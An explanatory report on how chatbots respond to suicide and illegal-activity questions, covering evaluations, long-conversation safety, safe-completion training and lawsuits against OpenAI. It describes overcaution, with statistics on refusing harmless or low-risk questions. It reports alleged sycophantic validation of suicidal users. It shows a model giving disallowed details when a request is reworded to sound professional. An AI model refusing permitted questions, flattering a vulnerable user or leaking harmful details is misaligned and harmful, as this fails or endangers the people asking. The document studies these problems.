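The overall share of questions a chatbot refuses can hide differences in which questions it answers and in how it responds in the app and through the API. Across all 30 questions, in app and API together, ChatGPT gave direct answers 64.6% of the time and Grok 64.5%. Yet Grok answered 43% of the very-high-risk questions through the API, while ChatGPT answered almost none. In the apps, ChatGPT nearly always responded directly to two requests for advice, one from a person having suicidal thoughts and one about such a person. Grok's app never did so in 200 attempts, although the same Grok model answered both requests every time through the API.

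Scoring only dangerous questions doesn't solve the problem, because a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. In the 2025 study, Gemini looked like the safest of the three chatbots on high-risk questions, but it also refused to say how many people die by suicide each year. Anyone who saw only its refusal rate on those high-risk questions would have mistaken a general reluctance to discuss suicide for good judgement about risk.

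Ash, a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI, showed the same difficulty in 2026. *Beyond Simulations*, four of whose six authors work for the company, describes Ash's directness as better matched to risk than that of the OpenAI models. Ash gave no direct answers to high-risk questions, but it directly answered only 5% of very-low-risk questions, compared with 18% of medium-risk ones. A chatbot meant for therapeutic conversation has less reason than a general one to supply statistics, but Ash's low rate of direct answers is still weak evidence that it can tell a dangerous question from a harmless one.

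Stock hotline replies are harder to detect because coding answers as direct or nondirect does not separate them from better ones. Cantor and colleagues give an example of a direct answer to someone who reports suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. It contains encouragement to seek help, crisis numbers and reassurance that the person is not alone. Under this coding, it counts as a substantive answer. That may be reasonable for a first message, but a reply that engaged with the person's situation would be coded the same way.

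Another question comes from someone who says they have exhausted all options and asks whether suicide may be justified. Clinicians rated the question high risk, so a nondirect answer counts as cautious. A curt apology, a hotline number and a patient soft refusal are all nondirect, but the person asking would hardly find them equivalent. The researchers also warn that refusing to engage can do harm.

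The clinicians' scale rates the request for advice from someone with suicidal thoughts as medium risk, above the question about online resources. That rating may reflect the person's vulnerability more than the danger of the information. Higher risk is a reason to say less in response to a question about lethality, but a vulnerable person asking for help needs a fuller and more careful answer. A chatbot that became less direct as the rating rose would therefore fail the people most in need.

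Tests of the quality of help find weaknesses even where basic safety is good. Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm and held firm when they pushed back. But it concluded that Claude could not reliably choose between giving information, listening and referring someone elsewhere for help. It advised teenagers, whom Anthropic bars from the Claude app, not to rely on Claude for emotional support.

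Judging the quality of answers also takes more work than counting refusals. A small model can identify direct answers about as accurately as a person can, but appropriateness is harder to judge. RAND's *AI Models Are Skilled at Identifying Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (2025) reports that models rated replies to suicidal people as more appropriate than clinical experts did. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason for clinicians to check any appropriateness score from an AI grader.

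### Anthropic's own results

Among developers other than OpenAI, Anthropic has published some of the more detailed figures. In a late 2025 post, it described tests in which Claude responds to a single message about suicide or self-harm. The company wrote the messages itself and sorted them into requests that were clearly concerning, benign or ambiguous, with the ambiguous group including fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress.

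Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of requests that involved clear risk, Sonnet 4.5 to 98.7%, Haiku 4.5 to 99.3%, and the older Opus 4.1 to 97.2%. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of benign requests, while Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.1 refused none. Publishing the two rates separately prevents a model from looking good just by refusing more. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic also tells researchers seeking grants to measure both harm and over-refusal.

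These scores seem to conflict with RAND's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 48% of very-high-risk questions through the API. Both tests left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude receives in Anthropic's own app. The tests used different versions of Claude, but their content probably matters more. Anthropic's example of a clear risk is a user in crisis who asks for details of methods. RAND's questions about lethality don't indicate who is asking or why, so Anthropic might well class them as ambiguous, and its post doesn't include a score for ambiguous messages. Developers and clinicians are most likely to disagree about what counts as a good answer to such messages.

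RAND and Anthropic also use different criteria to judge responses. RAND asks whether a chatbot gave specific information, which two readers can usually agree on, and publishes the rate for every question. Anthropic asks whether the response was appropriate, so it could in principle count a cold refusal or an inadequate hotline reply as a failure. But Anthropic doesn't explain in its post who or what judged the single-message answers, or how they treated a reply that was safe but unhelpful. Its in-house experts help decide what Claude should do in sensitive conversations, so the company is partly measuring agreement with its own standard.

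The summaries in later documents contain less about self-harm. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), a report on the model's safety tests, describes its mental-health results as comparable to those of Claude Opus 5 and says that it rarely refused benign requests. Scores are hard to compare across cards because the categories change. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic had separated suicide and self-harm from eating disorders, which it had tested together for earlier cards.

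Anthropic has also added a safety classifier to its app that scans for signs of suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and displays a banner with crisis services when it finds them. The helpline company ThroughLine maintains the listings, which cover more than 170 countries. RAND's researchers collected the text of each response, so they may not have counted a banner that appeared beside it.

### Causes, users and longer conversations

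When Claude refuses a question in the app but answers it through the API, part of the difference probably comes from something other than the model's training, possibly the system prompt, a filter or another feature of the app. Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, publish the system prompts for their apps, but according to Cantor and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta had not disclosed theirs. Outsiders can therefore measure the gap but can't fully explain it.

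Training clearly contributes to chatbots' caution about suicide questions. Even through the API, the share of direct answers fell from 100% for very-low-risk questions to 25% for very-high-risk ones, and the researchers attribute this to post-training. They cannot say how much of the drop is due to RLHF, which can be only one part of post-training. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on both human preferences and data the company generates from its own ideas about Claude's character.

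The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic alone has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and a newer model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two versions differ only in their safeguards. Companies can also change their apps without notice.

Real users' messages rarely resemble test questions. In an audit of 20,000 conversations with Ash, Stamatis and colleagues found a user who had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. The safety classifier missed the later coded messages, though the model interpreted them correctly and offered crisis resources. Stamatis and colleagues counted a conversation as a failure only if no crisis resources appeared, although they warn that judging safety by the presence of hotline text can mislead. Neither the audit nor the RAND studies measured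 whether people were safer afterwards.

Single-question tests also don't show how a chatbot responds as a conversation continues. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of Anthropic's scenarios with several messages, well below its score on single messages that involved clear risk. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), AI researchers and practising therapists tested another model with simulated users who disclosed more and more signs of risk. The model appeared to withdraw from them as the conversation went on.

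## ChatGPT in long conversations about suicide

A test that opens a new conversation for every question can't reveal faults that appear only after hours or weeks of messages. OpenAI acknowledged such faults in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025. It wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

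ChatGPT automatically blocks replies that its safety classifiers identify as contrary to its safety training. OpenAI also reported that some replies that should have been blocked got through because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

OpenAI gave no failure rates by conversation length, so "degrade" could mean two things. Long conversations may go wrong because they give the model more chances to fail, or because each reply is riskier than the one before.

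### More chances to fail

Suppose that each reply has a 0.5% chance of breaking the safety rules, an invented figure, and that a failure in one reply makes no other failure more or less likely. With p as the chance of failure per reply, the chance of at least one failure in n replies is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Replies | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 22% |
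| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |

In this example, the model's 200th reply is as likely to be safe as its first, but most people who receive 200 replies get at least one unsafe one.

A model can score lower on long conversations simply because each additional reply is another chance to fail. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 98.6% on Anthropic's clear-risk single messages but 86% on its longer scenarios. If one bad reply fails a whole scenario, ten independent replies at 98.6% each would bring the pass rate down to 87%. The two tests used different messages, so the match may be a coincidence, but the gap alone doesn't prove that Claude gets worse as a conversation continues.

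Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because some users constantly return to a dangerous subject and others never raise one. If half of all conversations have a 1% chance of failure per reply and the other half have none, the average is still 0.5%, but only 43% of 200-reply conversations contain a failure. The failures then affect fewer people, but each person in the higher-risk half can expect about two.

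A safety classifier that blocked nine in ten bad replies would reduce the rate of bad replies to 0.05%, and the chance of at least one over 200 replies to about 10%. But this assumes that the classifier's misses are random. If it consistently underestimates the risk of one kind of content, a user who keeps returning to that subject gets little protection.

### Replies that become riskier

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so the prompt x in the training objective can be a transcript of hundreds of messages. Human feedback on such long transcripts is expensive, and OpenAI did not say in its post how long the conversations in ChatGPT's safety training were. If most were short, the model's caution at the 200th reply depends on how well it generalises to transcripts unlike those it trained on.

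Earlier messages can also steer later ones. Pretraining trained the model to continue a text consistently with what came before, which in a conversation includes the chatbot's own replies. After a hundred messages in which the chatbot has acted as an intimate friend, it is likely to continue in that role, and one bad reply could make the next more likely. The same mechanism can make a model too cautious, as when Anthropic's early assistant stayed evasive after one objectionable message.

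### Sycophancy

Human feedback may also teach a model sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false or harmful. Suppose a user writes that crisis lines are useless, and labellers compare two equally kind replies, only one of which agrees. If 60% of labellers prefer that reply, training amplifies the preference, as it did with the hotline number. With β at 0.5, a model that agreed in 30% of its replies before training would agree in 49% afterwards.

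A labeller who sees only one exchange can't tell that the chatbot has already sided with the user fifty times. The written policy can make the judgement harder, because it also requires sympathy. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to use supportive, empathic language with people who want to hurt themselves. Telling someone that their despair is understandable is close to saying the same of the conclusion they draw from it, and a hurried labeller could score both as empathy.

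Sycophancy can become more dangerous over a long conversation even if the chatbot doesn't agree more often. A chatbot that agrees with half of what a user writes will agree with worse things as the user's messages become darker.

In August 2025, OpenAI listed sycophancy among the problems it was working on. It said that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than earlier models and had reduced undesirable responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say how common those responses had been.

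Florida's attorney general has cited a Washington Post review of 47,000 conversations that found ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no", according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. By itself, the ratio is weak evidence of sycophancy, because many ordinary requests deserve a yes. It would be more useful to know how often ChatGPT agreed when it should have objected.

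### How an experiment could separate the explanations

Counting the conversations that went wrong can't show whether the model fails at a constant rate throughout a conversation or fails more often as it goes on. Suppose the failure rate rises steadily from 0.1% at the first reply to 0.9% at the 200th. The average rate is 0.5%, and the chance of at least one failure is 63%, the same as at a constant 0.5%, but the failures tend to occur later. At the constant rate, any stretch of 50 replies has a 22% chance of containing a failure. At the rising rate, the chance is about 10% for the first 50 replies and 33% for the last 50.

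Comparing early and late replies in real conversations would help, but people may disclose more as they go on, so a model might fail more often later because the messages are harder to answer. The 2025 clinical evaluation with simulated users has the same problem. The model appeared to withdraw, but either the length of the conversation or the growing severity of the disclosures could explain this.

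An experiment can avoid this by keeping the final message the same and varying what comes before it. Researchers could test the same disclosure many times in each of three positions, as the opening message, after 200 messages about cooking, and after 200 messages in which the chatbot has acted as a close friend. Equal failure rates would suggest accumulation. A higher rate after the cooking messages would suggest that length itself weakens the training. If only the friendship transcript raised the rate, the content of earlier messages would be responsible. The researchers could then rewrite the chatbot's most agreeable replies in that transcript to measure how much sycophancy contributes.

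A developer can reduce the risk that accumulates over many replies by lowering the failure rate of every reply, adding another layer of protection or shortening conversations. ChatGPT already suggests a break during very long sessions. If replies become riskier as a conversation gets longer, training on long transcripts is the more direct solution.

### The Carrier lawsuit

On 11 June 2026, Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court over the death of her daughter Alice, according to The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026). Alice, a web developer in Montreal, died in 2025 at 24.

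Alice's mother alleges that her daughter began using ChatGPT in 2023 to troubleshoot computers and gaming consoles. The following year, Alice started asking it about her suicidal thoughts, and at first it told her to contact a crisis hotline or emergency services. As OpenAI updated ChatGPT to sound more human, Alice confided in it more. It criticised her partner, told her that her feelings were valid and encouraged her to keep talking. When she told it about suicidal thoughts and an attempt, it again suggested a hotline, but agreed with her when she said hotlines were not helpful. According to her mother, Alice told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times, but OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or flagged one for human review.

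This account resembles OpenAI's example, in which ChatGPT correctly refers a user to a hotline but much later gives a harmful answer. Even if every allegation is true, the account doesn't show that conversation length was the cause. OpenAI changed ChatGPT during the period, so the version Alice confided in later differed from the one that first referred her to a hotline. ChatGPT also suggested a hotline again later and gave way only when she objected, which looks more like sycophancy than a gradual loss of safety training.

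The lack of human review may have been a product decision rather than a malfunction. In August 2025, OpenAI described a team of reviewers for users planning to harm other people. It mentioned no such team for self-harm, and said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

OpenAI's spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the version of ChatGPT Alice had used was no longer available. The spokesperson added that the company had continued to improve its responses in sensitive situations with advice from mental health experts. The statement, as The Straits Times reported it, did not address the individual allegations.

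Carrier accuses OpenAI of negligent design and of failing to warn users. She is seeking damages, warnings on the platform and a court order that would make ChatGPT automatically end conversations about self-harm. Ending these conversations would limit how much context accumulates, although a user could immediately start another. It would also require a classifier to identify them, and it could cut off someone who has told nobody else.

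### Other lawsuits up to December 2026

Carrier's lawyers said that 18 similar suits were already part of a coordinated California proceeding called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court had approved coordination of the first 12 early in 2026 and paused them until a trial judge could be assigned. The court found that the cases raised common questions of law and fact, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs.

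In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at the age of 16, allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that, to the extent that anything could be called a cause, his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

The request for coordination described eight cases, five of them over deaths. The people who died were aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of those five suits allege a violation of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and expected them to join the proceeding.

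Coordinating the lawsuits doesn't address the merits of their claims, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out. An earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character.AI, settled before the court ruled on the merits. Courts still have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product, because product liability law traditionally doesn't cover services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Courts also haven't settled whether the constitutional right to free speech protects a chatbot's output.

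A related federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a judge let the suit continue alongside a state suit over his mother's death. The judge decided only that the two suits differed enough for both to proceed.

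State governments have also sued. Florida filed first, on 1 June 2026, with claims including negligence, defective design and public nuisance (Tom's Hardware, *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*). OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but a judge there returned it to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, made a new filing on 28 September (WLRN, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*). He asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, which does not mention a ruling on the request.

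Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, citing sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulates users to keep them engaged (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Oregon made a similar allegation when it sued on 17 November (Freedom Bunker, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*, 2026). OpenAI had written in 2025 that its goal was not to hold people's attention. Transcripts of sycophantic replies can't settle the dispute, because training on human ratings could produce such replies without anyone intending it. Internal documents about how OpenAI chose its training signals would be better evidence.

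Suits over two mass shootings concern what OpenAI owes to people other than its users. In November 2026 the company asked a court to dismiss claims over a shooting at Florida State University (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a Canadian shooting, it argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

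Available coverage up to late November 2026 includes no report of a trial or a ruling on the merits in the coordinated cases or in Florida's suit. Based on that coverage, no court has found that ChatGPT caused a death, that its sycophancy was a design defect, or that its safeguards weakened as conversations grew longer.

### Context training and safety summaries

On 14 May 2026, a few weeks before Carrier sued, OpenAI announced changes for cases where risk becomes clear only gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary request can take on a different meaning after earlier signs of distress. For instance, a question about finding a new home for a dog may be routine from someone moving abroad, but worrying from someone who wrote an hour earlier that they did not want to live.

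OpenAI worked with mental health experts to revise its written policy and then trained ChatGPT to use such earlier signs. The model should recognise the change in meaning, withhold harmful details and guide the person towards support, without overreacting in ordinary conversations.

This training is not enough when the warning sign appeared in a separate conversation that the model can't see. For these cases, OpenAI added safety summaries, short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited, unspecified time and says they are not general long-term memory. A note could matter for someone who mentions suicidal thoughts a dozen times over many months, as Alice Carrier allegedly did.

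OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Long single conversations, model not named | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

The company gave no starting rates and did not say whether these improvements are percentage points or relative increases. If the model originally gave the safe response 40% of the time, a 50% improvement could mean a new rate of 90% or 60%.

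The figures limit how high the starting rate could have been, because the new rate can't exceed 100%. For suicide and self-harm in long single conversations, the starting rate was at most 67% if the increase was relative, and at most 50% if it was in percentage points. Either way, the model originally failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these tests. For GPT-5.5 Instant across conversations, the corresponding limits are 72% and 61%.

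OpenAI chose challenging cases for these tests, so the ceilings are weak evidence about everyday use. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed over 95% reliability in long conversations. That figure must have come from an easier test or a different model, since a score that high could not improve by 50%.

The improvement also suggests that at least some of the failures were systematic. The tests measured whether the model let earlier messages change its response to a later one, and training in that skill would probably do little to prevent random slips at a constant rate. But the model may never have learned the skill properly, rather than losing it as a conversation grew.

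Safety summaries can introduce errors. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety, but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. These averages don't show how many summaries contained a serious mistake. If a summary confused a novelist's character with the novelist, for example, ChatGPT could become needlessly wary in later conversations, and the novelist might not know why. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries, but such a test could easily miss rare mistakes about individual users.

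## Requests about illegal activity, from refusal to safe completion

People who write about suicide are usually writing about themselves or someone they know, and the message often shows it. A question about a crime reveals less about the person asking. "How do fake rental listings work?" could come from a tenant who has just lost a deposit, a criminology student, a novelist or someone planning to post a fake listing. All four may type the same words, so a model that can only comply or refuse has to treat them alike.

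A chatbot often can't tell whether a request involves illegal activity, because legality can depend on the user's country, age and licences. An adult can buy cannabis legally in Canada but a 15-year-old can't, and in Japan neither can. Setting off a fireworks display is routine work for a licensed technician but may be an offence for someone without a licence. The chatbot rarely knows these details about a user, and it usually can't verify what the user claims.

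Developers call a request dual-use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses and the prompt doesn't show which one the user intends. Whether an answer to such a request is appropriate often depends on how much detail it gives. A model can explain that rental scammers typically copy photos of a real flat, advertise it at a low rent, invent a reason why nobody can view it and ask for a deposit in advance. This explanation helps tenants, students and novelists, and an offender would learn little from it that consumer advice pages don't already publish. If the model wrote a finished listing and messages to overcome a hesitant tenant's doubts, it would be doing part of a scammer's work, no matter who asked. A novelist might have a good use for those messages too, so limiting detail still withholds help from some legitimate users.

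### The old boundary

OpenAI's earlier written policy on illegal behaviour required the model to refuse any prompt that sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or that too closely resembled such a request. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) defend this policy as appropriate for early models such as the first GPT-4, but argue that it wastes the abilities of newer models, which can reason about a request before answering.

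Their main example is a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance. They put it to o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, in two wordings that asked for the same information. When the question read like an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full, with component specifications. When it began by asking the model to explain how to do it, o3 refused outright. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how common the fault was. It does show that a boundary based on apparent intent can let a dangerous user who sounds professional get the details and deny them to a harmless user who sounds blunt.

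### Rewarding the answer

The test under the revised policy is whether an answer would meaningfully facilitate harm, that is, materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, ideas for wrongdoing and disclosure of sensitive data can all do this. A question about car thieves' most effective strategies, for example, now gets a broad overview of commonly known methods. But if the user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

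In the first of two training stages, a reasoning model reads a prompt together with the relevant part of the written policy and chooses between a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal that offers alternatives. Another model filters out unsafe answers. The model in training then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the prompt alone. In one training example, a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with earbuds in a bag. The model declines, explains that this is illegal and suggests saving up for a pair.

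The second stage is reinforcement learning with a new reward:

r = h · s

Here h is the answer's helpfulness and s is its safety, both between 0 and 1. A fully compliant answer gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline violations score in between. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well and offering something useful instead.

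For the question about rental listings, with invented scores, the reward might work as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt apology | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Overview with warning signs | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview plus a ready-made listing and messages | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

The apology is safe but receives almost no reward, so training pushes the model toward answers that score higher. Under rule-based rewards, a high ordinary reward could outweigh the penalties. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores prevents this for the worst answers, because an answer with a safety score of zero gets zero reward however helpful it is.

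Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores is less strict near the policy boundary. If an answer slightly too detailed for the policy scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, its reward would be 0.72, higher than that of the fully compliant overview. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the policy, but under this formula a small violation can increase the reward if it makes the answer helpful enough. How often that happens depends on how harshly the safety grader scores borderline answers.

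Refusals remain part of the method. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company's models should behave, lists refusal and safe completion as the two exceptions to following a user's instructions (OpenAI, 2025).

### Harmful, dual-use and harmless prompts

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair used a setup similar to that of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, and differed only in whether safety training rewarded refusals or safe completions. The other pair was two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in architecture, training data and general ability, so any improvement can't be attributed to the safety method alone.

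The researchers tested the models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, two thirds of them about illegal activity. Each model answered every prompt four times. An AI grader judged whether each answer broke the written policy and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4. Another grader sorted the prompts by intent.

| Prompts | Safe completions against refusals, controlled pair | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
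|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar safety, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | 9 points safer, more helpful |
| Harmful | Similar safety, over 1 point more helpful | 10 points safer, more helpful |

The dual-use result in the controlled pair is the best evidence for safe-completion training, because the two models were meant to differ only in their safety training. On harmful prompts about illegal activity, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the one trained to refuse. The researchers expected the additional failures to be mild.

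The large gain in helpfulness on harmful prompts is partly due to how helpfulness is scored. The scale gives a hard refusal 1 and a refusal with some safety advice 2, so a model can gain a point just by adding the advice. Unsafe answers are also left out of the helpfulness average. When o3 gave a licensed technician everything needed for a display, the grader could mark the answer unsafe and so exclude it from o3's average. GPT-5 withheld the figures and offered a checklist for the supplier, which is less useful to that technician.

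A separate human evaluation partly addresses this objection, because reviewers compared the helpfulness of all answers, including unsafe ones. They judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled pair, they found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model more helpful in 30%, with the rest tied. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe or borderline safe, compared with 87% of the refusal model's. They also found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful than o3, by 56% to 32%, and rated more of its answers safe or borderline safe, by 90% to 85%.

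### How bad the remaining failures were

Marking answers only as safe or unsafe treats a vague hint and full instructions as the same failure. Yuan and colleagues therefore had a model rate how severe and how likely the harm from each unsafe answer would be. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's failures were milder.

On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's, including 3.7% at the highest level. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers overall, so its share fell not simply because it added mild failures. In the human evaluation, clearly unsafe answers fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

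The reward formula is a plausible explanation. If training rewards only a correct refusal, every wrong answer to a harmful prompt gets the same low score, so training does not favor mild failures over severe ones. The new reward gives a borderline violation a higher score than a severe one.

### OpenAI's scores on hard prompts

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* says that both the reasoning and chat versions of GPT-5 received the new training. The chat version still failed often on difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August version of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, with the version released on 3 October. The not_unsafe score, the share of tests in which the model produced no disallowed content, rose from 0.720 to 0.800 for nonviolent illegal activity and from 0.782 to 0.834 for violent illegal activity. The updated model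 still produced disallowed content in 20% of the nonviolent tests and about 17% of the violent ones.

OpenAI warns that it built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. This also complicates comparisons over time, because a test made from one model's failures tends to favour its successors, which may have different weaknesses.

Later scores are much higher. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, gives these not_unsafe scores for the models without external safeguards:

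| Model | Nonviolent illegal activity | Violent illegal activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.934 | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.957 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.987 | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 0.997 | 0.959 |

OpenAI advises against comparing scores from different system cards, because its policies, graders and test sets change, so the apparent fall in failures on nonviolent requests from 28% to 0.3% in a year is not a reliable measure of improvement. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.925 for violent illegal activity in the May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, 2.4 points more than in August. The direction of change is still fairly clear within the August table. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly lower than the June model on violent requests, but the difference is not statistically significant.

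According to the May card, however, GPT-5.3 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.2 Instant in both categories, falling from 0.947 to 0.927 for nonviolent requests and from 0.959 to 0.925 for violent ones. The reasoning models did better. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.993 for nonviolent requests and 0.979 for violent ones, and that GPT-5.4 had a perfect score for nonviolent requests. Scores this close to the maximum make it hard to tell models apart, which is why OpenAI had replaced an earlier set of tests.

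OpenAI also tests whether its models follow stricter rules when answering teenagers. On hard prompts about age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.865 and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.725, but OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the models on its tests for teenagers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) renames the measure "safe completion rate" and reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on every safety evaluation. The new name can mislead because a curt refusal still counts as a safe completion.

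### Over-refusal

As with questions about suicide, these scores need a measure of over-refusal beside them. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, use two rates:

Over-refusal rate = harmless prompts refused / all harmless prompts

Correct refusal rate = harmful prompts refused / all harmful prompts

Some safety benchmarks include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. For example, a model should explain how to blow up a balloon but refuse to help someone rob a casino. Refusal rates suit models that either comply or refuse. They can mislead for a model trained on safe completions, because a safe overview in response to a harmful prompt counts as a missed refusal, while a uselessly vague answer to a harmless prompt counts as a success.

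Over-refusal is partly a side effect of how models learn. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues trained three small open models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the smallest about 75%. But the refusal rate for harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones also rose, to over 20%. During training, the smallest model's probability of refusing ordinary prompts, such as what happens when a hurricane forms, temporarily reached about 10%.

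The researchers explain this with a simple relationship:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a harmful prompt in the training data and x′ is another prompt. K measures how strongly updating the model on x carries over to x′, and ΔP is the resulting change in the probability of refusing x′. For a harmful prompt and its harmless look-alike, K was high throughout training. Teaching the model to refuse a question about getting rid of people the user dislikes therefore also makes it more likely to refuse one about eliminating jobs at a company.

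Their remedy is an extra training stage before the model learns to refuse. They used 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes to push the model's internal representations of the two groups apart, so that later refusals would spread less to harmless prompts. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety or general ability. One of their five tests uses XSTest, the collection that also supplied the look-alikes for training, so the other four are better evidence that the method works on new prompts. The largest model they tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

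Other remedies don't change the model's parameters. Chang and colleagues check the first answer against an estimate of whether the prompt deserves a refusal, and intervene only when the two clearly conflict. They point out that such a system can always replace a dangerous answer with a standard refusal, but can correct an unnecessary refusal only by asking the same model to try again, and the model may refuse again. *ALTSTEER* (2026) doesn't change which prompts the model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

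OpenAI claims that Astra improved on both kinds of error in its general tests, handling harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. Its results on biology prompts show a more complicated picture:

| Result on biology prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, severe risk | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
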